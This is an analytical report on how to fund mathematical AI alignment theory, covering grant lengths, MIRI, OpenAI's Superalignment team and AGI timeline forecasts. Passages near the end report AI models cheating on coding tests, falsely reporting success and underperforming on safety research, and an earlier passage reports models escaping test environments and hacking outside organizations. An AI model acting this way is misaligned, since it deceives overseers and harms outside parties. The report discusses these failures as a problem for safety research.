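The Mathematical AI Safety Institute tries to bring more mathematicians into AI safety. Its scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Coefficient gave the institute an initial $10 million. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop advanced AI models.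 Astral Codex Ten describes larger plans to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 for September 2027.

At $250,000 per researcher per year, 30 people for half a year would cost $3.75 million, which the first grant easily covers. A hundred people for a full year would cost $25 million, so the plans for autumn 2027 probably need more money. A one-semester grant is short, but it suits professors with permanent jobs to return to, as at the Institute for Advanced Study. If only three of the 30 visitors took up alignment theory for good, the programme would have paid $1.25 million for each. An endowed chair costs about five times as much. The programme is too new for anyone to know how many visitors will stay with the subject.

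Coefficient also wants to fund new organizations in stages. Its Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, with more for exceptional teams. The first stage could support six theorists for two years, which would cost $1.8 million at $150,000 per person per year. They might struggle to get the second-stage funding, because it is for organizations that want to grow. At the same rate, $20 million would pay 20 theorists for more than six years, but an unusual agenda may have only five people in the world able to work on it. A group that is already the right size might need another $5 million to continue its work without expanding.

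In his letter, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains the interest in growth by saying that new organizations take more of a grantmaker's time at first but can later use far more money. Some start with a small grant. Coefficient first gave $250,000 in 2019 to the project that became MATS, whose first round had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people per round. But Berger attributes the growth in technical grants in 2025 to AI progress that made experiments more useful, which is not an argument for funding theory.

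### The organization ARIA did not fund

In 2025, ARIA planned to create a large nonprofit. Its Safeguarded AI programme aimed to combine models of the world with mathematical proofs to check what AI systems do. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered a single £18 million grant to an organization that would develop the machine learning for this. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, an earlier phase had provided for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

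ARIA stopped the selection after applications closed on 1 October. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought he would probably choose none of the applicants, because ordinary commercial progress would soon provide most of what the new team was supposed to build. A colleague suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed. The programme has since moved towards software security, where ARIA funds teams that work in eight-week cycles.

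The decision was reasonable, and probably better than spending £18 million on a task that others were about to finish. It also shows a risk for organizations with one defined goal: someone else may reach it first. Researchers who had spent months on a proposal lost their chance at a large, long-term grant before it began. ARIA's seed grants, including those to Kosoy and Dovetail, have lasted longer than the larger plan.

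### MIRI had the money and stopped anyway

MIRI is the best test of whether large, patient funding is enough. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. It still made a much larger grant in 2017, and others followed.

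| Year | Donor | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy, partly with money from Ben Delo | $7,703,750 | 2 years |
| 2021 | An anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15,592,829 | 2021 to 2025 |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum | $4,378,159 | None stated |

These five gifts total about $34 million, almost as much as the Long-Term Future Fund has granted since 2017. Good Ventures lists the 2019 grant as general support, like the one from 2017. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years, which implies spending of about $7.3 million a year.

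The anonymous gift was spread over the longest period. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) explains that MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of it a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021) compares the gift to a multi-year grant. At MIRI's 2020 spending level, the gift guaranteed about a third of the budget for four years.

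This money did not all go to agent foundations. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI concentrated on a new research programme that needed more engineering, and by the end of 2020 its leaders thought that effort had largely failed. The agent foundations team continued on a smaller scale and produced results. In 2021, for example, seven years after MIRI set out the agent foundations agenda, Scott Garrabrant presented "finite factored sets", a mathematical framework for inferring which events come before others from the way they depend on each other.

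In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It no longer expected alignment research to succeed quickly enough unless governments slowed AI down, and it had found politicians and the public more receptive than expected. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

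The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In that month's newsletter, MIRI praised the team's research but said that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic that such work would bring significant results within "the relevant timeframes". A commenter from MIRI added that he was glad the work existed, but that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

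A lack of money does not explain the loss of MIRI's theory team. The anonymous gift still allowed MIRI to spend $2.5 million in 2024 and $5.6 million in 2025, and MIRI ended 2024, after the team had gone, with about two years of reserves. Theory did compete for money with the new policy and communications teams, so a much richer MIRI might have kept theory as well. But its leaders had about a decade of evidence about the research, far more than any grant panel would have, and chose to spend the money elsewhere.

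MIRI may have been right to stop its agent foundations work. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf would count the freedom to stop as an advantage and a good reason to be willing to start. The decision does not prove that the agenda was a mistake, though. A MIRI employee commenting on MIRI's fundraising post (2025) still thought the agent foundations team had been an excellent bet at the time. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers expected AI to match human abilities within ten years, and the median estimate was nine. That would leave time for a six-year agenda, but perhaps not for one that had already taken ten years and was still far from its goal.

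The closure was hard on the theorists, even though they had had a stable employer for years. When Abram Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he had been out of work for over a month and had not yet found funding. Discussions leading up to the closure had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and he then had to apply for grants and jobs, which left him hardly better off than a researcher whose grant was not renewed.

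A salary from a large nonprofit is still safer than a series of one-year grants. If such an organization has a 10% chance each year of ending its theory programme, a theorist there has a 59% chance of six paid years. If a fund has the same risk of closing, the chance is 19% on one-year grants and 58% on three-year grants. The 10% is a guess, because one programme that lasted ten years is too little evidence for a good estimate.

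Besides money, theorists therefore need someone in charge who continues to think the research is worth doing, and a large gift to their employer cannot guarantee that. A donor who wants to support a particular agenda could instead let the money follow the researchers if they leave. MIRI considered a similar arrangement, in which an independent team would have its own restricted funding and use MIRI's legal and financial services. One person who helped the team look for a new home had at first opposed the split, but came to think the researchers would be better off with their own budget than in an organization that had lost hope in their work.

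## Theory teams inside AI companies

AI companies can pay theorists more than any nonprofit can, and they don't require grant applications. They also have models that nobody outside can use. Theorists need those models to check whether a definition fits the most capable systems, and increasingly to do the mathematics itself. Hemmadi reports that in May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that Jacob Tsimerman had tried to solve.

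A theorist who joins an AI company gives up control over the topic in exchange for a salary that may last decades. A manager can dissolve the team at any time or move its members to urgent product work, whereas a researcher with eight months left on a grant can usually count on spending them on the same work.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would try, within four years, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead it. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years.

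OpenAI's Superalignment team was mainly a machine learning team, though a few theorists, such as Scott Aaronson, worked alongside it. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work. OpenAI called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and advertised for machine learning experts. The team's history is therefore better evidence of how long a company's commitments last than of how companies treat theory.

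The commitment lasted ten months, less than a one-year grant. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

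The promise was vague enough to make this easy. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the fourth year. The first reading would have given the team four times as much computing power as the second. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total three years later.

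In practice, the team had a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. A four-year plan on quarterly budgets needs 15 renewals. Even with a 95% chance of an adequate budget at each renewal, the chance of an adequate budget all 15 times is 46%. MIRI's anonymous donor made a much firmer commitment by specifying how much MIRI could spend each year.

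Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the computing shortage. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said the team had struggled to get computing power from the beginning. Several thought Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about the budget. As at MIRI, the work depended on the support of very few people, and one of them, Sutskever, suddenly lost his influence.

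Theorists could have managed with little computing power, so the change in priorities after Leike left was a bigger threat to their work. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theory for future ones. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", which theorists can't provide if they need three years to reach their first definition.

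Nobody on the team had to lose their salary, so the reorganization was gentler than a refused grant renewal. Even so, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the cofounder John Schulman. They had much better prospects than the postdocs who lost jobs in the NIH studies, but OpenAI still lost their experience.

### What Scott Aaronson's leave produced

Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022 on a two-year leave from his tenured job in Austin. The alignment team was most interested in debate as a way to supervise AI. Complexity theorists had proved that a weak but honest verifier can check the claims of a far more powerful and untrustworthy prover. OpenAI hoped that these theorems would show how people could get truthful answers from a superhuman AI system.

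The theorems apply only to precise mathematical statements, and nobody knows how to turn "this AI will be nice" into one. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, written more than three years after he was recruited, Aaronson still only hopes to do something exciting with the idea.

Aaronson's best-known result, a watermark for text written by language models, was about a different problem, and he had it before ChatGPT came out. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks one at random. The watermark replaces some of this randomness with numbers that look random but come from a secret key. The probabilities stay the same, so the text is no worse, but anyone with the key can test whether the word choices follow the secret numbers. Translating the text into another language removes the watermark.

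OpenAI never used Aaronson's watermarking method, partly because it feared that customers would dislike watermarks and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind has since built something very similar into its Gemini models, though it gives few people access to the detection tool. So working inside a company didn't get the idea into that company's product. But other theorists, several of them at universities, took up the idea, and Aaronson says their insights go well beyond his own. The idea succeeded by the accumulation test, largely through work done outside OpenAI.

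The end of the Superalignment team had little effect on Aaronson. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI*, in May 2024, that his leave was due to end that summer anyway. He said he would be open to similar arrangements but expected to remain mainly an academic, because he never wanted to speak for an organization or censor himself about the central problems he was working on. Like many visitors to the Institute for Advanced Study, he had a permanent job to return to. A young theorist without tenure would have had to look for work or accept whatever OpenAI offered next.

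Aaronson's priorities also shifted while he was there. After the fight over Altman's dismissal, he concluded that only dramatic empirical evidence would ever slow AI down, which made research on dangerous capabilities seem more important to him relative to other safety work. He attributed the shift to what he had seen, and nobody seems to have pressured him into it.

### Jacob Tsimerman's change of plan

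In July 2026, Tsimerman announced that he would leave the University of Toronto within weeks to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He thought such work was best done inside a machine learning laboratory, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. By 8 September he was scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

Accounts differ on whether Tsimerman started at OpenAI. Hemmadi writes that he took leave from Toronto to work there. In *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Jackson says that Tsimerman instead founded the institute with Andrew Critch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Either way, he changed course in less than two months. The institute has no corporate affiliation, but Tsimerman says it will collaborate with OpenAI and other AI companies.

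This is weak evidence about working inside an AI company, because he probably had too little time to learn what it is like. But it shows that a nonprofit can now attract someone an AI company also wanted. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he argues for involving mathematicians because nobody has the right ideas for safe superintelligence yet, and mathematicians are "extremely comfortable" when they don't know the answers.

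### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much alignment theory Google DeepMind and Anthropic now support. Neither seems to have announced a team devoted to it. Resolution believes that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", and that most of those bets are purely empirical. Resolution's founders are probably well informed, since Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, but they are also trying to hire theorists, which gives them a reason to make the companies look unattractive.

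Leike's well-known move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits their description. He went to continue the kind of work that Superalignment had done, which was mostly experimental. Google DeepMind helps fund the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, but the grants go to people outside the company.

None of the three theory agendas followed in this report grew up inside a company. Paul Christiano could have tried to develop heuristic arguments at OpenAI, where, as Aaronson recounts, he had helped start the safety group with Dario Amodei and others, but he left and founded ARC. Companies may well employ a few theorists who publish little and whose managers leave them alone. Outsiders would hardly notice them, whereas theorists who leave to start something new get noticed.

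### Two reasons to stay outside

Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to models, good security and a view of what the company was training. They gave two reasons for staying independent.

One reason Resolution's founders gave for working outside AI companies was that "we might need to yell". They hope to find ways to align advanced AI, but they may find only proofs and experiments that show how hard this is. They think it would be easier to say so loudly from outside.

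Kahn reports that in 2024 OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that they risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that it was changing the paperwork. Aaronson, a contractor without shares, said that as far as he knew he had signed no such agreement.

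The most prominent people from AI companies who speak out have usually resigned first. David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned about the race between developers. Some speak out while still employed. That summer, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development.

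An outside group that needs unreleased models is less independent, because it has to ask the companies for them and so has some reason to keep its criticism polite. Theorists who don't need to test their theorems on the newest models are freer to criticize.

The founders' other reason was a "pull to uniformity". A company may sincerely promise a new employee the freedom to pursue an unusual approach, but the employee will find it hard to keep away from urgent safety work on existing models.

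This worry seems well founded. In the summer of 2026, AI models escaped from test environments and hacked outside organizations. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson says that companies now need far more rigour and redundancy than they did a few months earlier. A manager who moved a theorist to that problem would have a good reason, and the theorist might agree. But a six-year agenda won't get far if its theorists are moved to a new emergency every year.

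### The companies' side

OpenAI itself has argued that much theoretical work belongs outside AI companies. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, but that they "do not retain a comparative advantage" in many other kinds of inquiry. OpenAI wants outsiders to develop conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organization's plans, partly because today's dominant methods may stop working as AI advances.

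Suppose a company would make an experimenter three times as productive as a university would, but a theorist only 1.2 times as productive. Both would get more done at the company, but if it has room for only one more person, it gains most by hiring the experimenter and leaving the theorist at the university. This reasoning, which economists call comparative advantage, also explains the pull toward experiments that Resolution warns of, because a theorist who can also run experiments is worth more to the company running them.

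The numbers could change, however, if unreleased models become much better at mathematics than public ones. A theorist inside a company might then become five times as productive, and theory would belong there too. For that, the models would have to help choose definitions as well as prove theorems. According to Resolution, they still lack the judgement of the best human researchers.

There is also a good argument for keeping safety research close to the models. OpenAI prefers to release systems gradually so that problems appear early and it can learn which safeguards work. A theorist working there would soon hear if a theorem's assumptions were wrong. Robinson accepts that gradual release worked well for chatbots, but thinks it is inadequate for systems that act in the world.

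Aaronson wrote that in two years at OpenAI he never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. He said everyone he met there was earnest about safety, though he mostly met people who worked on it. He left open whether good intentions can survive bad incentives.

OpenAI's grant was worth about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the Alignment Project's first round. The company had no say in which projects were selected. At the round's average grant of £450,000, the money would pay for about 12 projects. At $150,000 a year, it could support eight independent theorists for six years. OpenAI wrote that the field benefits from "sustained investment" in exploratory research, but its money went into a single round, and the programme has not opened a second.

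### Laboratories without products

Some investors now pay for AI research years before there is anything to sell. According to Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, *The Economist* counted 29 new laboratories that together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product.

The best-known example is Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. It raised $1 billion within four months and has reportedly raised $8 billion in total. It describes safe superintelligence as its only goal and product.

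In one sense, the investors are more patient than the funder of a one-year grant. They have already provided enough to pay salaries for many years, and no panel will ask a researcher for a paper next spring. But they expect an extremely valuable product, and theory interests them only if it helps to build one. Safe Superintelligence also plans to advance AI capabilities, while keeping safety ahead, and this could use up the money quickly. It would then need another round of investment, much as a researcher needs a grant renewed, but for far more money. In a downturn, investors could refuse to provide it, which is the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf described.

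A theorist there would also depend on Sutskever's judgement. The company is only two and a half years old, so nobody can tell yet whether it would keep funding a line of theory that had produced nothing after five years.

Secrecy is another drawback. Only just over half of the 29 laboratories had published any code. Outsiders cannot build on a definition that a laboratory keeps secret, and a theorist who resigns will probably have to leave it behind. A grantee whose funding stops can at least post the unfinished work online.

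## Whether long commitments make sense if advanced AI is near

A donor who pays for ten years of theory expects the results to matter at the end. If companies build superintelligence in two years, whatever the theorist finds in the remaining eight will come too late to affect how they train it or whether they release it. The donor could have spent the money on work that was ready in time. MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations largely for this reason.

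The objection that advanced AI may arrive too soon applies to long research agendas, however funders pay for them. A ten-year agenda takes ten years whether it is funded by one grant or ten. A funder convinced that advanced AI is two years away shouldn't fund even the first year of such an agenda, unless that year's work is useful by itself. Short grants help a funder who is unsure how much time is left and wants to be able to stop.

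### How soon forecasters expect it

Geoffrey Irving of Resolution told 80,000 Hours that superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, though it could take ten. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI with all human cognitive abilities, by 2028 or 2029. In December 2025 he was still saying five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and the public pay attention. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a weaker "minimal" AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* in September.

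The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the middle of the year, the group judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo had led. His colleague Brendan Halstead was more cautious, giving a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

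Some forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive shortened again in November, after the evaluation group METR reported on how much AI is speeding up AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Kokotajlo's baseline is now an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, sees a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz takes these warnings seriously but thinks people have changed their minds too much, and he advises readers to also be ready for a fairly normal 2029.

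Others expect much slower change. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, rules out AGI this decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outdo 90% of professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. But the panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. It expected AI to manage software tasks of three to four hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and an Anthropic model had already exceeded three hours when the survey closed.

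80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive, found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. A funder therefore has to plan without knowing the arrival date.

### Weighting an agenda by the chance of having time

Toby Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates on which advanced AI might arrive. According to a summary of his *Broad timelines*, he gives the example of a book with a one in five chance of appearing too late, which still has 80% of the expected value it would have if it were sure to appear in time. A funder can value a theory agenda the same way, by discounting it for the chance that its results come too late.

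Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord's essay presents it, left more time than his reputation suggests. He gave a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, leaving 24% for later dates. Ord counts AI as transformative if it could, for example, take over from humanity or double the pace of technological progress. The three terms end in January 2029, 2033 and 2037, about when research agendas of two, six and ten years would end if they started now.

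| Length of agenda | Chance of finishing before transformative AI |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 72% |
| 6 years | 37% |
| 10 years | 24% |

Ten years of salary could instead pay for five two-year projects in a row. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any point within a given term, an average of 2.2 of those projects would finish in time. The ten-year agenda has a 24% chance of finishing in time, so to match them, its result would have to be worth about nine times as much as one two-year result. With no deadline, it would have to be worth five times as much. Even on Kokotajlo's figures, then, the deadline less than doubles how valuable the ten-year result has to be.

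He has since shortened his forecast. If the chance for the current term doubled to 56% and the later chances shrank in proportion, a ten-year agenda would have only a 15% chance of finishing in time. But the comparison would still be nine to one, because the change would hurt two-year projects just as much. A funder who expects advanced AI within two years should prefer projects that take months, which would rule out many two-year experiments as well as ten-year agendas.

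By the expert panel's figures, the chance of AGI by 2039 is 20% (80% of 25%), so a ten-year agenda has at least an 80% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. A funder who gives Kokotajlo's older forecast and the panel's equal weight would use about 52%.

These calculations treat a result as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each possible date by its probability and by how much difference the work could make if that date were right. One commenter on Ord's essay thinks work makes more difference if AI comes soon, because those scenarios are more dangerous and fewer people have prepared for them. He adds that work aimed at early dates is usually still useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later dates is less often useful if AI comes early. His argument is reasonable for experiments on current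 models but weaker for theory, because a theorist forced to finish in two years may have to drop the question that made the work worth funding.

### Leaving theory for AI systems to finish

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a research agenda can be valuable even if people don't finish it before advanced AI arrives. He expects AI systems to take over alignment research at some point, and he thinks people will be better able to direct them towards ideas that people already partly understand. Without an existing agenda, people will have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov therefore supports work that people alone could not make practical for decades, and his main example is agent foundations.

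Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that the leaders of AI companies may decide what their AI workforce studies, and that they probably won't assign any of it to an agenda they don't respect. He advises researchers to focus on credibility and on a widely accepted explanation of how their work would help. Theorists would then again be under pressure to produce legible output, this time for company leaders.

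John Wentworth answered that researchers outside the companies can already put nearly the best models to work on their own agendas. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control the computing power and may keep most of it for themselves. Later events partly support both views. Anthropic sells access to Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models in the world, but the public could not use the OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

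Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thinks short timelines make long-term research about a tenth as useful. He worries that AI systems could inherit a mistaken framework and entrench it, and he suspects that theorists favor Nesov's argument because it lets them carry on as before. If an unfinished agenda keeps a tenth of its value, a ten-year agenda on Kokotajlo's older figures is worth 0.24 + (0.76 × 0.1), or about 32% of its full value. If it keeps half, the figure is 62%. Nesov's argument therefore makes a large difference only if AI systems can do much of the remaining work and people can trust the results.

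A theorist can make this more likely by recording which definitions failed and why. A later AI system could probably reconstruct a missing proof, but it would have a harder time discovering why the theorist abandoned a definition that looked promising. A good record takes weeks to write, so even a one-year grant can pay for it, provided the funder asks for it and doesn't treat it as an admission of failure.

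### AI that speeds up theory

AI may also shorten the time the research agenda takes. Resolution cites as encouraging the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which came from an automated system working through a large set of well-defined problems. But for its own research, it plans to start with something closer to ordinary programming with AI agents, in which people and machines gradually build one large piece of work.

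Irving thinks AI could automate theory sooner than experiments. Companies train models most easily on tasks that a computer can mark, and a computer can check proofs. He pictures theorists proposing definitions while AI systems generate conjectures about them, prove some and find counterexamples to others. He also hopes that alignment needs only shallow mathematics. For example, nobody has a good definition of an AI system that is very fast and relies on a huge collection of rules of thumb, but he thinks researchers might make progress on that in six months to a year.

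Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research to pursue. The number is rhetorical, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 training methods, of which ten are safe. If all ten pass the experiments, along with a tenth of the unsafe ones, 109 methods remain and only 9% of them are safe. If the researchers then demand a proof, and all ten safe methods but only a tenth of the remaining unsafe ones can satisfy it, about half of the methods left are safe.

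An unsafe method can satisfy the proof because a theorem covers only what its definitions describe. If the definition of "safe" leaves out some kind of deception, a computer will accept a valid proof that a system deceptive in that way is "safe". Resolution accepts that its theories will be simplified and that even a formal proof will need experiments to back it up.

### What a proof checker can't do

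The unit distance conjecture was a precise statement, and mathematicians agreed on what would settle it. Alignment theory has few such statements. Resolution itself suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

The time saved by faster proofs depends on how a theorist's work is divided. Suppose a six-year agenda consists of four years of looking for definitions and two years of proving theorems. If AI speeds up only the second stage, making it ten times as fast, the agenda still takes 4.2 years. But testing a definition mostly means proving things with it, so faster proofs should also speed up the search for definitions. If that search becomes twice as fast, the agenda takes 2.2 years.

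Recent models are weaker at the parts of research that a computer can't check. One of these is choosing a definition, which takes judgement that people acquire through long experience and close mentorship. Resolution's founders don't think models have caught up. The gap may be closing. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste", the ability to judge which work is worth doing, but those tests used only tasks with verifiable answers. Irving doesn't know of a curve showing how fast models are improving at everything else, but would like to see one.

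A model may also do worse on some work than it could. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A proof checker would catch a false proof from such a model, but it can't show that the model could have found a proof and didn't. A theorist might then abandon a good definition because the model made no progress with it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could mislead people badly even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Irving and Jacob Pfau co-wrote it, so Resolution's leaders know the problem well. The paper distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" tasks, where they may not. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see how it behaves, so they have to test substitutes,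 such as honesty in an evaluation, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the real danger. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and people are often bad at it.

AI models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Training that rewards AI systems for research people approve of makes this worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers don't notice. Some errors will also be unlike human ones. For example, an AI might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under test that someone is checking it for deception. Reviewers will also be short of time, because AI systems can write papers much faster than people can read them.

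Correct papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion if they all depend on the same false assumption. AI systems with the same training are likely to share assumptions, so their research could have this problem. In most sciences later work would expose the mistake, but in alignment a company might release a dangerous system first.

Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role in the later stages of automation to that of a funding body judging the results of a grant. If they are right, people will have the same difficulty that grantmakers have in judging a theorist's first year, on a much larger scale. Formal theory avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to judge whether a checked proof is valid. People would still have to judge whether the theorem matters, so the field will need theorists with good judgement even after AI systems can prove almost anything.

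### Longer salaries and larger computing budgets

One-year grants do less harm if AI speeds up theoretical work, but they become adequate only if AI also greatly speeds up the search for definitions. The table applies the earlier 80% chance of renewal to the six-year agenda.

| Effect of AI | Years needed | Chance of full funding, one-year grants | Chance of full funding, three-year grants |
|---|---|---|---|
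| None | 6 | 33% | 80% |
| Proofs ten times as fast | 4.2 | 41% | 80% |
| Search for definitions also twice as fast | 2.2 | 64% | 100% |
| Whole agenda six times as fast | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Funders would also learn more from each year of work. If a theorist could test ten definitions in a year instead of one, a competent reader could judge much better whether the approach was making progress. That strengthens the case for staged funding, which was weak for theory mainly because funders could learn so little from a single year.

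Longer grants cost more if AI arrives early. On Kokotajlo's older figures, a funder who commits to three years at once, instead of one year at a time, will pay on average for about half a year of work after transformative AI has arrived. At $150,000 a year, that is roughly $80,000 out of $450,000. This seems a reasonable price for guaranteeing the theorist three years of funding, since annual renewals would give only a 64% chance of it. For a ten-year commitment, the equivalent figure is about $720,000 out of $1.5 million, and a permanent endowment is even harder to justify on these forecasts.

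Irving doubts that funders will ever be able to wait until forecasts agree and then switch to shorter projects. He expects people to still be arguing about timelines a week before somebody trains a superintelligent model. He also wants Resolution to avoid cutting off researchers without warning, even if one approach pulls ahead. General support would suit this uncertainty better than funding for a fixed project, because a theorist who came to believe that advanced AI was a year away could switch to the most useful work without asking for a new grant.

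AI could change the size of grants more than their length. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, which requires spending heavily on model use. It is preparing to raise at least ten times its initial target if the early research goes well. An independent theorist needs far less, but a grant that covers only a salary may no longer be enough. If computing were as expensive as the theorist, three years would cost $900,000. That is well above ARIA's limit of £500,000 and the $300,000 that the Transformative AI Fund rarely exceeds.

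Irving expects strong diminishing returns to spending on computing within any one area, which favours giving several theorists moderate computing budgets over giving one a huge budget. Jurkovic adds that researchers should put off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering easy. A funder can likewise postpone spending on computing, but not on people, because theorists who lose their income may have left the field by the time better models arrive.

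A funder could therefore promise three years of salary at the start but set the computing budget each year, when it knows what the latest models can do and what they cost. The agreement should state a minimum computing budget, since OpenAI's Superalignment team was promised only a vaguely defined share of the company's computing power and reportedly never received it.
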